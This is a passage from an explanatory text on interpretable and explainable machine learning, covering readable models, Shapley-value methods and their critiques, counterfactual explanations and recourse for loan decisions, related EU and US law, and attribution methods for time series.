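The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which the InterpretML library implements, learns the curves from thousands of very small decision trees. Each tree uses a single column and slightly reduces the remaining errors, and training cycles through the columns many times. The software then adds up each column's trees to produce one curve. It can also add terms for pairs of columns. To explain a prediction, a person reads one value off each curve and adds them up. Missing values get their own point on the curve, so their effect is visible.

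The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues was a forerunner of the EBM. Its asthma term was visible on a graph, so a developer could delete or correct the term. Retraining without the asthma column would be less reliable, because the model could learn the same pattern from correlated columns.

A small decision tree is also readable, because the explanation is the path from the first question to the answer. A rule list is simpler still. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who develops such models, gives an example that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Scikit-learn implements linear models and trees, and the imodels library implements rule lists. Using any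 of these models requires control over training.

Correlated columns can make even a readable model misleading. If debt and the number of loans rise and fall together on the same scale, a linear model can give them weights of 1.2 and 0, 0.6 and 0.6, or 2.2 and −1.0 and make almost the same predictions. The weights in the third version describe the model exactly but are weak evidence about borrowers, even though the −1.0 seems to suggest that taking out more loans makes people safer borrowers.

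### What a column does across the whole table

Global tools provide similar information about models that are too complex to read. The permutation test shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error rises, which gives that column's permutation importance.

Correlation can push the result in either direction. Take the earlier example in which x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, let both have variance 1, and let x₁ also be the correct answer. Three models that are all perfect on this data then get very different results:

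| Model | Rise in squared error, x₁ shuffled | Rise in squared error, x₂ shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 242 | 200 |

In the second model, each column compensates when the other is shuffled, and in the third, the shuffled rows are unlike any real ones. Shuffling both columns together gives 2 for all three models, which is another reason to group correlated columns.

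Permutation importance doesn't show whether a column raises or lowers the output. A partial dependence plot does. It sets the column to a value v in every row, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, rest of row i)

A partial dependence plot can be flat because opposite effects in different rows cancel, as they can in an average of local scores. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves avoid this by drawing one line per row. Scikit-learn implements both methods, which need only the model's outputs and a sample of rows.

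Both also create impossible rows when columns correlate, such as an applicant aged 20 with 35 years of work experience. Accumulated local effects (ALE), which the dalex library implements, largely avoid this. ALE divides the column's range into short intervals. For each interval, it takes only the rows whose values fall there, changes the column's value from the lower end to the upper end, and averages the change in output. It then adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

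For example, let f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ always equals x₁, so the output on real rows is x₁². Partial dependence combines each value v of x₁ with all values of x₂, whose average is 0.5, so it shows a straight line, v/2. ALE uses only rows where x₂ is close to v, and gives the curve v²/2. The two columns' ALE curves add up to v², which matches the model's output on real rows, whereas the two partial dependence lines add up to v.

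ALE still describes how the model responds to one column while the others stay fixed. For the model 11x₁ − 10x₂, the ALE curve for x₁ has a slope of 11, although in real cases x₁ and x₂ rise together by equal amounts, so the output rises by only 1 for each unit of x₁. ALE also requires ordered values, so somebody has to choose an order for a category such as type of housing before it can have a curve.

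### Exact Shapley values for trees

Many of the most accurate models for tables are ensembles of hundreds of decision trees. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for these models without running them on every subset of columns. It needs access to the trees' structure, and the shap library implements it.

Each leaf, or end point of a tree, adds a fixed amount L to the output if the row passes every test on the path to it. In a tree with six levels of tests, a leaf depends on at most six columns, even if the table has 46, which reduces the computation.

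To explain an applicant, the version of TreeSHAP that uses marginal removal compares them with a background row from the data. For one leaf, let a be the number of columns where only the applicant passes the tests, and b the number where only the background row does. (If both fail on some column, the leaf contributes nothing.) A mixture of the two rows reaches the leaf only if it takes all a columns from the applicant and all b from the background row. The average over all orders then has a simple formula. Each of the a columns gets

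L · (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

and each of the b columns gets

−L · a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

Suppose a leaf adds 0.6 to the log-odds for people with high debt and several late payments, and the applicant has both. Compared with a background row that has neither, debt and late payments each get 0.3. Compared with a row that also has high debt, late payments get the whole 0.6. TreeSHAP sums these amounts over all leaves and trees and averages them over the background rows. The result is exact only for those rows and that removal rule.

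If the user supplies no background rows, the shap library uses the tree itself to estimate the effect of an absent column. At each split on that column, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. This is faster than using background rows and captures some of the correlation between columns, but it is not true conditional removal. A column that no tree uses always gets zero, even if it is a copy of one that the trees do use. Anyone who publishes TreeSHAP scores should state whether they supplied background rows.

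For a purely additive model, marginal Shapley values add little to the graphs, because each value is the column's term minus that term's average, as in a linear model. If late payments contribute 0.2 to the log-odds on average across applicants, the Shapley value of the 0.8 term is 0.6.

### Rules for a single prediction

Some people find a rule easier to use than a list of scores. In 2018 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who had earlier developed LIME, presented Anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions A that almost always keeps the prediction the same, whatever happens to the other columns:

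P(f(z) = f(x) | z meets A) ≥ τ

where τ is usually 0.95. The search starts with no conditions and adds one at a time. It tests each candidate on altered rows that meet the conditions, and among the rules that pass it prefers the one that covers the most cases. An anchor for a refused applicant might be "at least two late payments and debts above half of income". For a case close to the boundary between two decisions, the rule may need so many conditions that it applies to hardly anyone else.

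LORE (local rule-based explanations), which Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses a small decision tree as a surrogate. A genetic algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines rows to create artificial applicants similar to the real one, some with the same decision and some with the opposite one. LORE then trains the tree on them. The real applicant's path through the tree is the rule, and nearby paths to the opposite decision show what could have changed the decision. Both Anchors and LORE are model-agnostic. The alibi library implements Anchors, and lore_sa implements LORE.

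Neither method guarantees that its rules hold. An anchor may have exceptions among the rows that the search didn't sample, and LORE's tree may differ from the model. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, prefer rules that a computer can prove. They define an "abductive explanation" as a set of columns whose values fix the prediction whatever values the other columns take, and from which no column can be dropped. They call a column relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

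Such proofs need the model's full structure. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that they are fast for decision trees and practical for random forests and boosted trees, but were still impractical for neural networks by 2022. A blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), argues that guarantees in this field tend to hold only for models simple enough not to need explaining. Boosted trees are an exception, because proofs are practical for them even though nobody can read hundreds of trees.

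### Can an irrelevant column outrank a relevant one?

Marques-Silva and Huang use their definition to argue against Shapley values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the smallest example, a tree with two yes-or-no columns, x₁ and x₂. If x₁ = 1, the tree returns 1. If x₁ = 0, it returns −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. All four combinations are equally common, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

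| Columns present | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. For x₂ the two changes are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. x₂ therefore gets all the credit, even though x₁ = 1 guarantees the output on its own and changing x₂ would do nothing. Switching between marginal and conditional removal wouldn't help, because the two columns are independent.

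The calculation is correct, and the disagreement is about what it means. Shapley values explain why the output is 1 rather than the average of 0.75. Knowing x₂ raises the expected output as long as x₁ is unknown. The zero for x₁ comes from two effects that cancel, like the zero for "bad" in "not bad". Three years before the critique, *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) had already described Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as aiming at two different kinds of correct explanation, even for trivial models. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls these kinds "neighbourhood" and "pointwise" explanations.

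In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) reject this defence. They doubt that the scores can be interpreted in any way that wouldn't mislead people when the decisive column gets zero. This is a fair objection to how people use SHAP, because most users take a zero score to mean that a column doesn't matter.

Because Shapley values compare a prediction with the average, a column's score can change when the model changes only its predictions for other people. *Explainability is Not a Game*, the later magazine version of the critique, gives a second example, in which a college predicts how many activities each student will join. The model always predicts 1 for honours students, yet for one honours student in the sciences, honours status gets a Shapley value of 0. If the model predicts fewer activities for arts students outside the honours programme, and its predictions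 for honours students stay the same, the score rises to 0.28 and honours status becomes the most important column.

The problem also occurs outside invented examples, but its frequency depends on how one counts. Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no columns. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant column outscored a relevant one for at least one input. Across all the functions, this happened for 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant column had the highest score for less than 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with such inputs exist for any larger number of columns.

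Huang and Marques-Silva also tested two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for recognising ripe fruit. An irrelevant column scored higher than a relevant one for 19.7% of inputs to the meningitis tree and 16.8% of inputs to the fruit tree. These percentages weight every possible combination of values equally, including combinations that few patients would have.

One of their cases actually supports the Shapley values. The first tree diagnoses the disease in a patient without petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin. Their absence is logically irrelevant, because the diagnosis would be the same with them, yet it gets a score of −0.14, larger in magnitude than the 0.04 of two relevant columns. In this tree, petechiae alone are enough for a diagnosis, so it is reasonable to count their absence as evidence against one. The logical definition can't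 represent evidence against a prediction when other evidence outweighs it.

In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) now blame only the value function v(S), not Shapley's formula. Instead of using the average output, they set v(S) to 1 if the columns in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. In the two-column example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, which is correct under their definition. Their tool nuSHAP estimates these scores. When it cannot check every possible input, it checks a sample of rows, and the guarantee covers only that sample.

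The corrected scores are never negative, so a lender can no longer see that income lowered the risk while debt raised it. For a numerical output, the user must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tables, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few columns. Average agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, so their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for the tables at the upper end. Low agreement also can't show which method is better, because the two measure different things. The logical method suits a user who wants to know what guaranteed a decision, while Shapley values suit one who wants to know what moved a risk score away from the average.

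### Should the model be readable in the first place?

Rudin would avoid this dispute by using readable models. In a widely read 2019 article, Rudin urged developers to use them for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and that users can't tell where it is wrong. Rudin also argued that readable models lose little accuracy on tables with meaningful columns, because many different models usually fit such data about equally well and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin's rule list for predicting arrests was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts used and whose formula was secret.

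The first argument is strong against surrogates such as LIME and LORE, which approximate the model. It is weaker against TreeSHAP, which computes an exact property of the model, although people can still misread that property. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends imperfect tools more broadly. It accepts many criticisms as guidance for research but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until its target has a perfect definition.

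Readability also depends on a model's size. Few people can keep 56 graphs in mind, and a decision tree with hundreds of leaves is no easier to follow than a black box. An EBM still has an advantage, because a person can check one column's graph at a time and know that the rest of the model uses that column only in the listed pairs.

The evidence on accuracy, including the pneumonia results, mostly supports Rudin. A 2025 study by Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven standard machine-learning models on twenty tables and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. TabArena, a larger benchmark from the same year, ranked EBMs below the leading boosted trees and neural networks. A ranking can make small differences look large, but even a small difference may be worth a lot to a bank with millions of loans. A practical approach is to train both an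 EBM and the black box and measure the difference in accuracy on the table in question. If the difference is negligible, there is little reason to accept the problems of post-hoc explanation.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, the newest competitors to boosted trees, are harder to interpret. One of them, TabPFN, is a transformer pre-trained on artificial tables. It takes the user's whole training table as part of its input. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes it as opaque compared with traditional models for tables, which usually offer clearer reasoning paths or explicit contributions.

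Permutation importance, partial dependence, ALE, Anchors and KernelSHAP also work for large networks that take the training table as input, because these methods need only a model's outputs. TreeSHAP doesn't, because these networks contain no trees. The main obstacle is speed, since every altered row requires another pass through the network, which also has to process the training table.

TabPFN is easier to explain than older models in one respect. To measure how well a model could do without a column, a developer normally has to retrain it. With TabPFN, the developer can simply delete the column from the table, as David Rundel and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Olsen and Christensen use the same property to estimate conditional Shapley values, either by giving TabPFN a separate table for each set of columns or by marking the absent columns as missing. But TabPFN in effect fits a new predictor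 to each reduced table, so the scores reflect the information in the data more than how the model made its original prediction.

Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents ShapPFN, which learns to produce Shapley values together with its predictions. It matched its baseline model's accuracy, with an AUC of 0.848, and took 0.06 seconds where KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. Its Shapley values agreed closely with KernelSHAP's (R² = 0.963, where 1 is perfect agreement). This makes Shapley values fast enough for interactive use, but a Shapley value of zero can still hide two effects that cancel.

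Shapley values also don't explain what happens inside the network. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* uses methods from language-model research to look for information in the activations of TabPFN, a transformer, and reports evidence of structured intermediate computation. It is, to its authors' knowledge, the first such analysis of TabPFN, so this work is years behind the equivalent research on language models.

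## What would have to change for the model to decide differently?

The additive credit model estimates one applicant's risk of default at 38%, mainly because of debt and late payments. Suppose the bank lends only when the risk is at most 30%. The scores show what raised this applicant's risk, but not how much would have to change for approval. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have been enough for the bank to approve the loan.

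Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate the idea with a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 and would have been accepted on £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. These explanations don't require the applicant to understand the model or the bank to publish it.

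### Finding the closest alternative

Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For an input x and a desired output y′, it looks for the alternative input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs far from the desired one, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The software raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It also searches from several random starting points, because one search can get stuck at a poor solution. The alibi library implements this version, which needs gradients.

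The distance has to compare columns with different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the values in column k and that column's median. (If more than half the rows share one value, like the heart rate of 0 in the pneumonia data, the MAD is zero and the user needs another scale.)

In log-odds, a risk of 30% is about −0.85, so the applicant's total has to fall by 0.35 from −0.5. Suppose the three columns look like this:

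| Column | Applicant's value | Effect on log-odds | Change needed | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | +0.4 each | 1 fewer | 1 | 1.00 |
| Debt | €12,000 | +0.1 per €1,000 | €3,500 less | €3,000 | 1.17 |
| Income | €25,000 | −0.02 per €1,000 | €17,500 more | €10,000 | 1.75 |

The closest counterfactual is one fewer late payment, which would reduce the risk to 29%. But the applicant can't undo a late payment. Paying off €3,500 of debt is a larger change by this measure, but it is possible.

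The formula for d also affects how many columns change. Adding up absolute differences favours sparse solutions, which change only a few columns. With squared differences, the closest solution would have about half a late payment fewer, €1,100 less debt and €2,400 more income. That is harder to explain to the applicant, and it isn't possible because late payments come in whole numbers.

### Making the advice usable

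A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that it resembles real cases. Some methods therefore search only among applicants in the data whom the model would approve. Others move from the refused applicant to an approved one in small steps through real cases.

One suggestion may not suit everybody, so it helps to offer several. Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan's DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations), from 2020, searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once. Besides penalising wrong outputs and long distances, it rewards diversity, which it measures as the determinant of a matrix K with entries

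Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 when they are identical and 0.75 when d is 1. The DiCE library offers a gradient-based search, as well as search methods that need only the model's outputs.

Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu focused on recourse, a person's ability to get a different decision by changing things within their control. Their 2019 method looks for the cheapest action a that meets two conditions:

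minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approved and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions this person can take. It might exclude any change to age or past payments and limit how much income can rise. The method needs the weights of a linear classifier. A solver then finds the easiest action that would change the decision, or proves that none exists.

An applicant with five late payments, no debt and an income of €20,000 has log-odds of −2.0 + 2.0 − 0.4 = −0.4, so they would need an extra €22,500 of income to be approved. If A(x) allows a rise of at most €5,000, the applicant has no recourse. An auditor can use such proofs to count the refused applicants without recourse.

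There are now many ways to search. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, implement 27 methods and sort them into six families:

| Family | Typical access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers and logic | The model's full structure | Slow for large models |
| Gradient search | Gradients | Can produce unrealistic inputs |
| Search in a learned, compressed version of the data | Training data, often gradients | Depends on the quality of the compression |
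| Search on a local surrogate | Outputs only | The surrogate may be wrong |
| Trial and error | Outputs only | Many runs, no guarantee of the best solution |
| Search among real cases | Outputs and a dataset | Needs similar cases with the desired outcome |

### Columns that people can't change

Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. Race could only be 0 for white or 1 for black, but the first results contained values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The researchers then allowed only 0 or 1. One black student with a grade average of 3.3 now needed 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4, because the measure of distance between the original and changed data did not account for grades varying much less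 than exam scores.

After they adjusted for this variation, the same student needed to have a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4 instead of 28, and to be white. The last condition is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the network treated students differently by race. The same network scored the white students, but their counterfactuals left race unchanged, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged can't show that race played no part.

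A lender advising applicants should keep race fixed in the search, but this also removes the evidence of discrimination. An auditor should therefore run a separate search in which race can change.

### Images, text and time series

The smallest change to an image that alters a model's decision is usually invisible to people. DeepFool, an algorithm for fooling image classifiers, finds tiny pixel changes that produce a different label, and Wachter and colleagues describe such changes as counterfactuals. The explanation is faithful because the change does alter the output, but it doesn't show which visible property mattered.

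Later methods use a generative model G, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. They search over z instead of over pixels:

λ · (f(G(z)) − y′)² + d(x, G(z))

StylEx, which Oran Lang and colleagues at Google presented in 2021, trains an image generator using the classifier's outputs and looks for single visual properties that change the prediction, such as whether an animal's mouth is open. Other methods use diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, and steer them with the classifier's gradients. The edits are easier to understand, but they depend on what the generator can draw. If it has learned to associate smiling with make-up, it may add both at once, and the user can't tell which the classifier responded to. Realistic edits also hide the classifier's sensitivity to invisible noise, which a security tester would want to know about.

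An early text method, by David Martens and Foster Provost, removed words from web pages until a classifier no longer labelled them "adult". It could not add words, and deletions often leave broken sentences. MiCE, by Alexis Ross, Ana Marasović and Matthew Peters (2021), writes replacements instead:

1. Train a language model to fill gaps in texts when given the correct label.
2. Use the classifier's gradients to find the most important words in a new text, and blank them out.
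3. Ask the language model to fill the gaps for the opposite label.
4. Try different numbers of gaps and keep the smallest edit that changes the classifier's prediction.

To change a model's decision about "The plot is dull but the acting is superb", MiCE might replace "superb" with "wooden". It needs gradients and labelled texts. Some language models can also propose such edits to explain their own answers.

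For time series, Eoin Delaney, Derek Greene and Mark Keane's Native Guide (2021) modifies the input by copying in part of a real series. To explain why a classifier labeled a heartbeat abnormal, it finds the most similar heartbeat that the classifier labels normal. It then copies a short segment from the normal heartbeat into the abnormal one and lengthens the segment until the prediction changes. The method needs the model's outputs and a dataset, plus internal activations if the user wants to start with the most important segment. The TSInterpret library implements it. Copying a real segment keeps its shape realistic, but the series can jump where the segment meets the rest of it.

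People can also make the edits themselves. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that places every series in a dataset on a two-dimensional map. Users change part of a series and see where the new version appears, which helps them find the border between two classes.

### Can people rely on the advice?

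One decision usually has many counterfactuals. In the credit example, any mix of changes that lowers the log-odds by 0.35 would change the decision, so there are infinitely many. Whoever picks the explanation can choose a convenient one, such as a change in income that draws attention away from race. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. One is then more likely to be useful, but the lender still chooses which ones to list. Letting applicants enter their own changes and see the result would give them more control.

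The advice can also stop working if the bank retrains its model. Suppose the applicant spends a year paying off €3,500, and meanwhile the retrained model's starting value rises from −2.0 to −1.9. The applicant's risk is now 32%, and the bank refuses again. In 2021, Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed searching for changes that still work under the worst model within a chosen range. If the starting value could rise by up to 0.1, the applicant would have to pay off €4,500. The extra €1,000 is unnecessary if the model stays the same, and it may not be enough if the model changes more than expected. More simply, the bank could promise to honour its advice for a fixed time. Advice that works for one model may also fail for another that fits the data equally well, which is the subject of *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026).

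A more basic objection is that changing an input may change the model's prediction without changing the real outcome in the same way, as with asthma in the pneumonia data. An applicant might close two bank accounts to get a loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. If many people do this, the number of accounts will stop predicting default, and the next model may ignore it.

Changing one feature can also change others. According to the table, the applicant needs €17,500 more income if everything else stays the same. But if each extra €1,000 of income also leads the applicant to pay off €150 of debt, the log-odds fall by 0.035 per €1,000 instead of 0.02, and €10,000 is enough. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera therefore proposed searching over actions and using a causal model to predict how each action changes the whole row. This requires knowledge of cause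 and effect that lenders rarely have. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses the case where the causal relationships are uncertain.

Wachter and colleagues reply that their counterfactuals describe only how a decision depends on the data, which requires no causal knowledge. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as explanations but not as advice, because an applicant who changes one thing about their circumstances often changes others too.

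### What lenders must explain by law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has since found one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested very good credit.

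The Court ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of such automated decisions, so that they can contest them. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, though the Court didn't require them. People must also be able to understand which of their data the system used, so "You needed €3,500 less debt", which leaves out late payments and income, would probably fall short on its own. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

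Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, a US lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days and either give specific reasons or explain how to request them. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required credit score. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew two circulars about these notices, one on complex algorithms and one on standard checklists of reasons, but the regulation still requires lenders to give the principal reasons. Its 2026 amendments concern other parts of the regulation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

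The reasons a lender gives for rejecting an applicant are closer to attributions than to counterfactuals. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who barely passed.

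For an additive model, comparing the applicant with all applicants gives the same scores as marginal Shapley values. A different comparison group can change the order of the reasons. Suppose the average debt term is 0.7 for all applicants and 0.8 for those who barely passed, while the average late-payment term is 0.2 for all applicants and 0.7 for those who barely passed. Late payments are then the main reason compared with all applicants (0.6 against 0.5 for debt), but debt is the main reason compared with those who barely passed (0.4 against 0.1 for late payments). With either group, the notice can list "debt" and "late payments" but leave out that paying off €3,500 would have been enough.

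## Why do time series need methods of their own?

Reordering the measurements of a heartbeat destroys it, whereas a bank can reorder the columns of its loan table without changing what they mean. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial dataset in which each series contains repeated spikes. The class of a series depends on whether the spikes point up or down and whether they come every 10 time steps or every 17. No single spike reveals the spacing, so separate scores for each spike can't show that the spacing mattered. Lag causes a similar problem. For example, a drug given at 9 a.m. may not affect a patient's predicted risk until the afternoon.

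As with pixels, neighbouring points also depend on each other, so every point in a stretch can get a low score even when the stretch as a whole was decisive. Scoring single points is slow because a series of 1,000 points has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, while the same series cut into ten windows has 1,024.

Most people can see whether a heatmap over a photograph of a dog covers the dog, but a heatmap over a signal is harder to judge. In *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, Schlegel and Keim (2021) review ways of drawing these heatmaps and find that even experts have trouble interpreting them. One reason is that attribution methods often score one time point as very important and the point next to it as irrelevant, whereas experts expect a model to respond to patterns.

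### Which variable, and when?

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether standard attribution methods could identify both the time steps and the variables that mattered. They generated series with 50 variables and 50 time steps. In a known part of each series, they usually added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained four kinds of network on these data and applied ten methods, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and occlusion.

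The methods often found the right time steps but marked almost every variable at those steps as important. A doctor, for example, would learn that something happened at 3 a.m., but not whether it involved the heart rate or the temperature. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of explanation method.

The structure of many networks suggests a reason. If the first layer combines all the variables at time t into a list of hidden values h, the gradient for variable i is

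∂f/∂xᵢₜ = Σₖ Wₖᵢ · ∂f/∂hₖₜ

where Wₖᵢ is the weight from variable i to hidden value k. The gradients ∂f/∂hₖₜ are the same for every variable at that time step, so an important moment tends to raise all their scores.

Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which separates the two questions:

1. Compute a saliency map with any attribution method.
2. Mask one whole time step, compute the map again, and add up the changes in the scores. The total is the time score of that step. Repeat this for every step.
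3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, mask one variable at a time and compute a variable score in the same way.
4. Multiply the two scores.

If 3 a.m. has a time score of 0.9, and heart rate and temperature have variable scores of 0.8 and 0.1 at that time, multiplying them gives final scores of 0.72 and 0.09. The maps improved substantially, but the method is slow. If ten of the 50 steps exceed the threshold, one explanation needs 1 + 50 + 500 = 551 saliency maps. The method needs the same access to the model as the attribution method it starts from. The TSInterpret library implements it.

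### Scoring time points

Other methods build time into the score itself. FIT (feature importance in time), which Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues presented in 2020, is for models that update their prediction at every time step. It measures how much of the latest change one variable accounts for:

score = KL(new ‖ old) − KL(new ‖ old plus variable i)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. "New" is the current prediction, "old" is the prediction without the latest measurements, and the last term adds back only the latest measurement of variable i. A generative model fills in the missing measurements.

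Suppose a patient's risk rises from 10% to 60%. If the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 50%, heart rate scores 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised it to 20%, blood pressure scores 0.75 − 0.38 = 0.37. The scores don't add up to the total change of 0.75, so they aren't shares of it. FIT needs the model's outputs and data to train the generative model. WinIT, a newer method, also counts effects on later predictions, so it can credit a drug that takes hours to work.

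Dynamask, by Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar (2021), learns a mask with a value m between 0 and 1 for every variable at every time step. It replaces each measurement x with

m · x + (1 − m) · μ

where μ can be the average of nearby measurements. If a heart rate of 120 has neighbours that average 90, a mask value of 0.8 changes it to 114. The software adjusts the mask to keep the prediction the same while preserving only a chosen share of the measurements. A penalty discourages sudden jumps in the mask from one time step to the next. Dynamask needs gradients, and the time_interpret library implements both Dynamask and FIT.

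A mask like this separates important measurements from unimportant ones but hardly ranks them. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) started with series of zeros and restored points in each method's order of importance until 90% of the network's predictions matched the originals. On recordings of pen movements, Dynamask needed 55% of the points and Integrated Gradients 12%. On brain recordings, Integrated Gradients needed 63% and Guided Backpropagation 2%. No method was best on every measure, and the researchers didn't tune any of them, which may have put Dynamask at a disadvantage.

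TimeX, by Owen Queen and colleagues (2023), trains one network to produce masks and a second to imitate the original model using only the unmasked parts. If the original model represents two heartbeats as similar, the second network is trained to do the same. TimeX therefore needs the model's internal activations as well as its outputs. Masked series can look unlike real ones, so TimeX++ (2024) also learns to turn masked series into complete, realistic ones that keep the same label.

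TIMING (2025) modifies Integrated Gradients. With a baseline of zero, the ordinary method runs the model only on copies of the series in which every value is scaled down by the same factor, so it never tests one segment without the others. TIMING keeps random segments at their real values and moves only the remaining points from the baseline to theirs. It repeats this with different segments and averages the results. Like Integrated Gradients, it needs access to the model's gradients.

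### Scoring windows

TimeSHAP, by João Bento and colleagues (2021), reduces the number of features by grouping old events. It starts at the most recent event and moves backwards until everything earlier has a negligible Shapley value as a group. It then treats those earlier events as one feature and uses KernelSHAP to score the recent events, the variables, and finally single measurements of important variables at important events. It needs only the model's outputs, and the timeshap library implements it.

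WindowSHAP, by Amin Nayebi and colleagues (2022), scores windows of several time steps. One version slides a window along the series and treats the window and everything outside it as two features. Suppose the model returns 0.9 for the full series, 0.7 for the window alone, 0.3 for the rest alone and 0.2 for neither. The window's Shapley value is the average of 0.7 − 0.2 and 0.9 − 0.3, which is 0.55. Each position takes only four runs of the model, but the result doesn't show how different windows interact. Another version starts with long windows and splits those with high scores. WindowSHAP works with any model, as does TSHAP (2025), which computes exact Shapley values over groups of neighbouring points.

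Scoring variables separately brings back some of the original problem, because ten windows for each of six variables make 60 features, which have more than a billion billion subsets. Fixed window boundaries can also split a heartbeat in two.

### Scoring shapes

A shapelet is a short pattern that helps to distinguish classes. Lexiang Ye and Eamonn Keogh introduced the idea in 2009. To check whether a series x contains a shapelet s of length L, the software compares s with every stretch of that length and keeps the smallest distance:

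d(x, s) = minₜ ‖xₜ…ₜ₊L₋₁ − s‖

The stretch of the series (1, 0, 3, 1, 0) closest to the shapelet (0, 3, 0) is (0, 3, 1), at a distance of 1. A classifier that uses only such distances has a built-in explanation, such as "this series contains a spike like this one". This approach requires being able to train the classifier yourself. The aeon library implements several versions of it.

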